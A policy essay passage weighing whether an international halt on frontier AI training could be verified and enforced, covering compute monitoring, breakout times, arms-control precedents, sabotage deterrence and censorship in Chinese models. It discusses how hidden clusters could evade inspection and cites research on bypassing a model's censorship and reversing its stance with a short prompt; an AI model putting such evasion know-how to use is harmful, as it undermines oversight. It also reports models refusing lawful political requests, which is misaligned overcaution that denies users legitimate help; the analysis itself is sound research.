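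Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. This is a single study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

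Electricity records can help find data centres if the Chinese utilities cooperate. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to every site with unusually high consumption, including smelters. This is practical for very large loads, but a data centre drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, is hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

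Public information gives some idea of how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. Those chips would be impossible to hide in one place, because they would need about a gigawatt of power, as much as a large city, but they would be much harder to find if they were spread over many sites.

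All these estimates assume that nobody is deliberately hiding anything. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Their pessimism deserves some weight because Koopmanschap helped write one of the eight proposals and has no obvious reason to make them look unworkable.

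### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. The two can use identical hardware and differ only in their code and data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to distinguish them without giving the inspectors the model:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
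2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their snapshots and ask for the matching transcripts.
4. The two sides jointly verify, in secure conditions, that training according to the transcript would have produced the snapshot.

A developer who trained a forbidden model would then have snapshots that no permitted transcript could explain. The number of chips inspectors would need to check depends on the size of the run. If the run used a fraction *q* of all registered chips, and checking any one of those chips would reveal it, inspectors who checked *n* random chips would miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. They would need to check about 3/*q* chips for a 95% chance of catching it. If China's 2.7 million or so H100-equivalents were each one chip, a 95% chance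 of catching a run on 1,000 of them would require checking about 8,100, which is a lot of work but possible.

Many existing chips lack the security features that Shavit's method requires, so Baker and colleagues also consider external devices. Network taps could copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure power use to show whether a data centre had done more computing than it declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, without needing a processor that both countries trust. It does not address undeclared chips.

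Most of this technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around both the built-in and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop security features that could withstand covert tampering by a state. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress, so they still expected the work to take another two to five years.

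Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough audits are not yet feasible. They would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

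The draft treaty would begin with permanent on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and slow network cables. Slow cables would hinder training because, at least with the methods of 2025, it requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors still could not tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to turn it off. This would be expensive, but inspectors could easily check that the chips had no power. The lack of better technology would therefore probably make an agreement expensive at first, but it does not make declared chips impossible to control.

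In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably too weak to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so their draft assumed inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption looks weaker now. If recursive self-improvement has begun, as Amodei believes, inspectors will also need to know what existing models are being used to do, and they acknowledge in the draft that nobody knows how hard that would be.

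### People who might reveal a hidden project

A secret AI project needs researchers, electricians, suppliers and guards, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use because they need no new technology. The draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. It would also let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers and monitor where they work.

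A project with many employees is hard to keep secret. DeepSeek-V3's technical paper lists 199 authors. If each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of informing, there would be about a 13% chance that nobody informed. But they would not act independently, because a government would choose loyal people, watch them and threaten their relatives. It might also need far fewer than 200 people. The head of an Amazon laboratory said that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with an enormous amount of compute.

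Interviews with researchers could easily be useless in China. The draft treaty allows a researcher's own government to oversee them to prevent misconduct, and a Chinese engineer is unlikely to expose a state project in front of a Chinese official. Intelligence agencies can collect information without Beijing's consent, but they may be unable to show other governments their evidence without revealing how they got it. The treaty would let the United States and China each keep its own intelligence operation and would give both everything the technical body learned.

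### How large a hidden project would have to be

Suppose that each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed at the standard precision for AI. A training run of *C* FLOP on *N* chips then takes

*C*/(4 × 10¹⁴ × *N*) seconds.

The table shows the result for the limit in the draft treaty and for the higher limit that Miotti and his co-authors proposed.

| Chips | How easy the site is to find | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
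|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | Usually visible unless deliberately hidden | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles many ordinary buildings | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 9½ months | 790 years |
| 16 | No registration required | 5 years | 5,000 years |

Sixteen chips would need about five years to cross the draft treaty's limit, so it is reasonable to leave clusters of that size alone. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume the chips use less precise arithmetic and so each do about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. By either estimate, 1,000 chips could cross the limit within about a month. A site that small might never show up on satellite images, so inspectors could not guarantee that nobody in China had crossed the limit this way.

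But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not be a superintelligence. With 2025 methods, it would be somewhat worse than DeepSeek-V3. The limit is low enough that a hidden project would have to go far past it before it became dangerous. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 hidden chips would take decades to train it and 10,000 would take eight years. The project would need around 100,000 chips to finish within a year, and sites of that size are very hard to hide.

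Better algorithms would shrink this margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for *t* years after the agreement began, a hidden project could reach the same capability in

*C*/(4 × 10¹⁴ × *N* × 3*ᵗ*) seconds.

After three years, 10,000 chips could finish in three and a half months a job that would originally have taken them eight years. After four years, 1,000 chips could finish it in one year. At this rate, the number of chips a cheat needs falls tenfold about every two years, so within roughly four years a dangerous project could shrink from a site that is very hard to hide to one inspectors might never find. The safe limit for an unregistered cluster would have to fall as quickly, and eventually it would be low enough to cover home computers.

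The factor of three comes from a period when thousands of researchers were publishing and experimenting freely, so a ban on research would presumably slow progress. But the factor is an average, and by one estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven on its own. Another invention like that could make a hidden cluster dangerous with hardly any warning. Each further year of open research before an agreement also leaves inspectors with a smaller margin when they start.

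At present, foreign governments would probably notice a project in China that needed 100,000 chips, even without much help from Beijing, but they probably could not find one that needed 1,000. The claim that nobody could check a ban there is therefore too strong. However, nobody knows how many chips superintelligence would require, and the number will change over time.

### Chips that China already has or makes itself

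The smuggled chips, perhaps a third of Chinese compute, are a problem because they have no honest sales records. If inspectors accounted for 99% of China's 2.7 million H100-equivalents, 27,000 would still be missing. Together, those could cross the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about a day, although reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take them almost three years.

One good reply is that smuggled chips mostly went to companies that want to use them openly. The draft would let owners who register their chips keep them, and would offer inducements such as cheap electricity. Another is that AI chips usually last only a few years, so if inspectors tracked all new ones, a hidden stockpile would gradually wear out with nothing to replace it. But by the calculation above, better algorithms could make the remaining chips more dangerous faster than they wore out, so the second reply also depends on slowing research.

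Chinese-made chips are harder to trace. American investigators can ask Nvidia whom it sold to, but Huawei's records are in China, where the government could alter them. Any agreement would have to put foreign inspectors inside the factories that make Huawei's chips, or stop production there. A secret factory is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly, and that this will probably remain true for some years.

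Huawei's past output is harder to establish. Because Huawei depends on foreign memory, the manufacturers' records would give investigators a rough check on how many chips it could have made, although some of that memory was smuggled too. This check will become less useful as China makes more of its own memory.

### Research that needs few chips

Counting chips cannot stop research that needs few of them. A handful of researchers could look for a more efficient training method on ordinary computers, and a different kind of AI might never need large data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that such small efforts would be hard to verify, though they expect intelligence agencies to notice any large effort.

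They reply that few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff, and think that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Knowing what 70,000 people are thinking about is much harder than interviewing 5,000.

Researchers usually have to test their ideas. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP, so a new technique in one of those runs would be evidence of forbidden research. A legal ban would also take away funding, publication and most of the collaboration that makes research fast. These measures could slow Chinese researchers considerably, but they could not prove that a secret state laboratory had stopped. This is the weakest part of the draft, and the rest depends on research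 slowing down.

### Military sites and inspections in both countries

A military base would be an obvious place for a government to hide an AI project. The draft treaty makes this easier by allowing less physical access to sensitive sites, where inspectors would rely more on automated monitoring. Some concession of this kind is necessary because neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese military would let a rival's inspectors move freely through its computer rooms. Inspectors could still track the chips that went in and measure the site's power use and heat from outside. These methods would reveal a lot about a large data centre but very little about a small one inside a base that already uses a lot of electricity.

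The draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a country has 24 hours to open a suspected site. It allows up to 20 a year in each country, which is enough to follow up good intelligence but far too few to search for hidden sites. The procedure also has a serious flaw in that Beijing could veto an inspection of its own territory, because each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose original members are the United States and China. Washington might treat a veto as an admission of guilt, but it would not learn what was in the building. A rule that let inspections go ahead unless both countries objected would work better, though both would find it harder to accept.

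The United States would have the same obligations. Chinese inspectors would work in American data centres and could refuse permission for an American training run. American companies would have to show their training code and data to the technical body's staff, and American researchers would have to answer questions from Chinese officials. The register of chips would show each country where to strike the other's data centres, and the draft states that gathering chips together makes them easier to disable.

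*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters. That would spare many companies from inspection but leave unchecked the smaller sites that satellites are worst at finding.

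Other safeguards are less burdensome. Shavit proposes that developers give inspectors cryptographic fingerprints of their training records instead of the records themselves. Under the draft treaty, staff would read code and data on site under supervision and could not take any storage devices away. These rules should prevent casual copying, but a trained spy who visited a data centre every day for years would probably still learn something useful. American companies have more to lose from such spying while they are ahead.

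## Enforcement, cheating and the record of earlier arms agreements

Discovering a forbidden AI project in China would achieve little if the project finished before anyone could stop it, or if nobody tried. Arms-control specialists have a way of measuring the time available to respond, developed mainly for nuclear weapons. Past agreements also give some idea of how states cheat and how other states respond.

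### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. The term became familiar through the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries. Negotiators asked how quickly Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, about 25 kilograms. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, this would have taken two to three months under a 2013 interim deal and more than 12 months under the final one. The final deal left Iran with 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 5,060 basic centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

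The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon. But enrichment needs large plants that inspectors can watch, while a small team could do much of the remaining work in secret. An AI agreement would limit training runs because they also need large facilities that inspectors can watch.

A long breakout time is useful only if other states can respond within it:

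time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that Iran would need to break out in about four weeks or less to succeed, presumably because anything slower would give others time to intervene. In January 2019 American intelligence agencies still credited Iran's compliance with keeping the breakout time at about a year, which left a generous margin. The United States had already left the deal by then, and Iran later expanded its enrichment. By December 2020 the breakout time was back to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

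For AI, a state that openly broke an agreement could move much faster than one that hid a few thousand chips. Under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), China would keep its chips in monitored data centres. If it expelled the inspectors and put a tenth of its roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents on one training run, those chips would complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about three and a half months at the useful speed assumed earlier. If algorithms had by then become three times as efficient each year for two years, reaching the same capability would take only 12 days. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce superintelligence, but the calculation shows how quickly the margin could disappear.

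Scher and colleagues considered lengthening the breakout time by dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Instead, they tried to speed up the response. Their treaty gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That would leave most of the time for action if a breakout took three months, but only about half if it took 12 days.

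### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials doubted this but could not disprove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989,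 and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit some sites, but the visits soon stopped, and Russia faced no serious penalty.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most discouraging precedent for a ban on AI research. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, just as forbidden research on algorithms can look like permitted research. The programme also stayed secret for some 15 years despite its enormous staff, so whistleblowers may be less reliable than one would expect from the number of people involved. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty, but the Soviet programme grew anyway. According to premise 1, China would do the same with AI after a unilateral American ban.

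The comparison with biological weapons is weaker on military value. The United States could safely give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage by cheating. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its rivalry with another country would have more reason to cheat, and the other country would have more to lose. But a frontier training run is much easier to detect than anthrax production, at least while it needs a hundred thousand chips.

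### Inspections under the INF treaty

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a plant but could not enter it. The researchers think inspectors similarly stationed outside a data centre could learn something from its power, heat and network traffic, but not enough to rule out forbidden training.

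The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the two countries had agreed. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and five years of complaints achieved nothing. The United States withdrew in 2019, which allowed it to build such missiles too but also removed the legal limit on Russia. This response was very slow compared with the speed of an AI breakout.

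Still, the INF treaty is good evidence that two hostile powers can accept each other's inspectors at sensitive sites, and the inspections worked well while they lasted. The inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would, because a missile is a large object with one purpose, while the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. The treaty also bound only the United States and the Soviet Union (and, later, Russia and some of the other former Soviet states). China, which was not a party, built a large force of the same kinds of missile, and American officials gave this as another reason for leaving. A joint halt between the United States and China would have the same problem if a third country could catch up.

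### The nuclear testing moratorium

The nearest precedent for a joint halt by matched steps is the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. Each country made its own public promise to stop. There were no inspectors, so each monitored the others with its own equipment, such as seismometers and aircraft that collected fallout. These could detect large explosions in the atmosphere but might miss small ones underground.

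The moratorium lasted nearly three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later exploded a bomb. It conducted more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. It had clearly been preparing for some time. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests in earnest until April 1962.

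No treaty forbade any of this, so "cheating" is too strong a word, but the Soviet Union got a head start by preparing during the pause. An AI company could do the same by writing code, collecting data and designing experiments while its chips stood idle. A country that joined a halt would therefore want to keep its data centres and engineers ready, which would shorten everyone's breakout time.

AI differs from nuclear testing in two ways that make an agreement harder. Countries around the world can readily detect a large nuclear test, but not a training run. And another test series improved arsenals that were already terrifying, whereas one successful AI project might create something entirely new. Arms control continued after the moratorium collapsed, however. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground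 tests because they could not agree how to verify a ban on them. The equivalent for AI would be to ban only the largest training runs.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited such experiments but had no strong penalties and relied on ethics committees for enforcement. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. The Chinese authorities appear to have learned of the births only when a journalist and He made the experiment public.

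They responded by stopping his work. His university dismissed him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

This case counts against the idea that Chinese authorities will never restrain their own scientists. It also suggests that they would punish a company that defied a ban they supported. But edited babies had no obvious military value, and He Jiankui had embarrassed the government. A Chinese court seems much less likely to imprison engineers for a secret project that the state had ordered. The punishment also came after the births. That may deter other scientists, but it would be too late if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal.

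### The missile gap

States can also wrongly believe that a rival is ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

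Americans could similarly overestimate a Chinese AI project. Chinese companies release their models, so Americans can measure their public progress far better than they could count Soviet missiles in 1958. But Americans couldn't test the models of a secret state project, and officials might assume the worst. Inspections can therefore protect an agreement from false suspicions of cheating as well as from real cheating, so a Chinese government that was keeping its promises would have some reason to want them.

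### How other states could respond to cheating

The simplest response to cheating is to resume development, which the United States could do without anyone's permission. If China secretly ran 10,000 chips for a year, one American site with 100,000 similar chips could do the same amount of computing in about five weeks. A slow, hidden project would therefore gain little unless it also discovered better methods. Even if China openly broke the ban, the United States could use its larger stock of chips to catch up, provided it had kept them working and noticed in time.

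But this response only protects the American position in the race. It does nothing to prevent superintelligence and would probably bring it closer. So people who mainly fear a Chinese lead should find an agreement easier to enforce than people who mainly fear loss of control, because only the second group needs a response that stops the project.

Cutting off chips to a country that cheated would slow it down without starting a new race. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has little left to threaten China with. A treaty that gave China monitored access to better chips would restore some leverage, because China could lose that access. The chips China already had would still work for years after a cutoff.

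Sanctions are also slow. They can be useful in a negotiation, as when the United Nations lifted most of its sanctions on Iran in return for the 2015 nuclear deal. But North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite sanctions. China has a much larger economy than either country and can retaliate, as it showed in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

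Miotti's case in Persuasion for enforcing a prohibition relies partly on the fact that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But that record covers only the use of nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired them outside the NPT. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence, which they compare to a mass nuclear exchange.

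Their draft treaty therefore has harsher penalties. The Executive Council could make a violator accept more monitoring or give up chips, and it could call for sanctions. As with challenge inspections, China or the United States could presumably block a finding against itself. But the treaty would also let any member act alone, as a last resort, on credible evidence of a banned project. That member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and would then have to explain its actions publicly. The other members would promise not to retaliate. It is hard to believe that either Beijing or Washington would keep that promise if the other bombed its territory.

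A state might also leave the treaty openly. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left. Because a departing state might refuse, Scher and colleagues mention some stronger options:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.
- New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.
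- Both countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

Any of these would allow a much faster response than sanctions and carry less risk of war than an airstrike. They would also let a rival switch off computers that hospitals and banks depend on, so both governments would hesitate to accept them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think that states could deter a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it, even without a treaty. In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

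*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would rather disable a rival's superintelligence project than wait for the outcome. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, and a country that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals might start with covert cyberattacks or by corrupting the model, then destroy data centres or chip supplies if that failed. Governments that expected this would have little reason to start such a project. The paper presents this partly as a forecast, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that such a standoff may happen by default.

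Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasise in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on prevention, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. A saboteur would not have to survive a first strike or even be identifiable, as long as the project failed. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are huge, hot and difficult to put underground, and because most AI laboratories have poor security. They want governments to tell one another which projects would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate, and to add verification over time.

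The idea of threatening force against data centres predates MAIM. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce an international moratorium. Under his proposal, governments would first agree on what was forbidden, whereas MAIM could operate before they had agreed on anything.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

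Critics complain that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. MIRI's David Abecassis objects that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that better monitoring would let states draw earlier lines. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have never defined exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

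The power grid is a weak comparison because a blackout is sudden and everyone would notice it, while automation is gradual. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement is already starting, companies could approach full autonomy without crossing the line on any particular day.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would mostly watch chips and data centres, though a better algorithm could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials even though DeepSeek was not a secret military project. Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a real bid, particularly if the work was spread over many laboratories. A spy who can monitor a project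 can often steal from it, so surveillance may also speed up the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a doctrine of striking early makes a mistaken estimate more dangerous and gives governments another reason to hide their work. The missile gap was an expensive mistake, and under such a doctrine it could have led to war. Arnold describes how each country might attack because it expected the other to attack first.

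It is also doubtful that the threat would deter a determined government. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assessed the proposal for RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their objection that a country that halts its programme loses essentially the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. The objection is easy to put in numbers. Let *V* be what a government expects to gain from superintelligence, *p* the probability that sabotage stops it, and *C* any further damage it would suffer in that case. If stopping voluntarily is worth zero, the threat deters only when

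*p* > *V*/(*V* + *C*).

If the further damage is worth a tenth of the prize, sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time to be a deterrent. If there is no further damage, no threat of sabotage is enough. Increasing the damage would mean threatening punishment as well as sabotage, which brings back the dangers of nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter. A rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real, but they would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

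Escalation is the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that the race could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American and British aircraft also bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. But China, unlike Iran and Iraq, has nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how it would react to an attack on its data centres. Cyberattacks would be less provocative than bombs, but also easier to recover from.

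Other researchers at RAND would rather reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI more resilient, so that the country could withstand a crisis without losing its technological progress. This proposal conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable and under which heavy protection counts as a provocation.

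An American government that adopted a unilateral ban might be tempted to use sabotage to keep China from taking the lead. It would have to keep sabotaging a nuclear-armed country for as long as the ban lasted, to stop work that China had never agreed to give up. In a joint halt, the threat of sabotage would be more credible and less likely to start a war by mistake, because China would have accepted a specific limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors could supply evidence of a violation. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect deterrence to lead towards agreements of this kind.

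## What would be different if China led

If inspections and threats failed, or if the United States stopped alone, China could end up with the best AI in the world. Premise 4 holds that this would be much worse for freedom than an American lead. People who defend it usually have several harms in mind, and Anthropic's paper on 2028 mentions all of these:

- Chinese models would carry the Communist Party's version of the facts.
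- The Party could repress people with fewer human enforcers.
- Other autocrats would buy the same tools.
- China's military could gain the upper hand over democracies.
- Chinese developers would take less care over safety.

Some of these harms would happen only if China led, while others require only that China have capable AI, which it already has or soon will. An American ban can cause only the harms that depend on a lead. It might even postpone the others, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models.

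### The Party's line in Chinese models

Chinese law requires political censorship of AI. Rules that took effect in August 2023 oblige public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it launches a service that could influence public opinion. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed this process, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

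Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models less than 3%. DeepSeek, the study's only Chinese model from 2025, refused about 36% of the time and gave completely wrong answers about 22% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

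Chinese models might answer differently just because they learn from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped. But Pan and Xu found that switching from Chinese to English made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu can't prove that the law caused the difference, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

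In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set abroad. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels when the same petition was set in China. American models were also more cautious about China, refusing 23% of the requests set there and none of those set abroad.

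The Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people most often, at 60%, compared with 33% for requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise even when the cause was pro-government. Chinese censors have long treated social media in a similar way, leaving up some criticism but usually removing calls to gather. When Liu and colleagues instead compared political requests with other harmful ones, they found no statistically significant difference between Chinese and American models.

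Chinese models also slant their answers without refusing outright. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics completely, and more often omitted or reframed information. CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Users who ask about other subjects will seldom notice any of this. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused fewer than 3% of items based on Wikipedia articles, mostly ones about Chinese politics.

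Foreign users can alter an open-weight model to try to remove its censorship, but just running it on their own computers is not enough. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored even when run locally and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 met 97% of them with a stock pro-government answer instead of a refusal. They selected prompts that R1 censored, so the number doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship. They also found a way of phrasing requests that avoided the censorship about 98% of the time.

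*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that other groups have reduced R1's refusals, while keeping most of its abilities, by retraining it on factual answers or editing its weights. But a model that no longer refuses can still be biased. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen that hobbyists had edited to stop it refusing. The model answered every question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but still said that Taiwan was part of the People's Republic. Four sentences of instructions at the start of a conversation reversed its position on Taiwan. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and tested only two pairs of heavily compressed models.

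Ko also asked an American model, made by Nvidia, whether Taiwan was part of the People's Republic. The probability of a yes was 91% when the question was written in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and 6% in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Simplified-character web pages about Taiwan use Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as traditional-character pages do, so the model's answer probably came partly from the web, though its developers had also used training data generated by Chinese models. Fortune (2026) describes similar research on Chinese propaganda in training data and notes that there is no evidence Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

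People in China will get censored AI whichever country leads, because the law requires it and Beijing blocks ChatGPT. Elsewhere, the effect depends on how many people use Chinese models. These models have already attracted many users there with low prices, even though China is behind, and a Chinese lead would probably attract more. The lead would matter most if the best model were Chinese and closed, because then nobody outside the company could retrain it.

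### Policing with fewer people

Dictators have always needed many people to obey them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. At that ratio, China would need nearly 8 million secret police, any of whom might take bribes, sympathise with protesters or join a coup. In the 2024 essay Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would remove this need. AI could assess every citizen for signs of dissent, and robot police would obey a single leader completely. Earlier dictatorships all ended eventually, but he thinks one with these powers might not.

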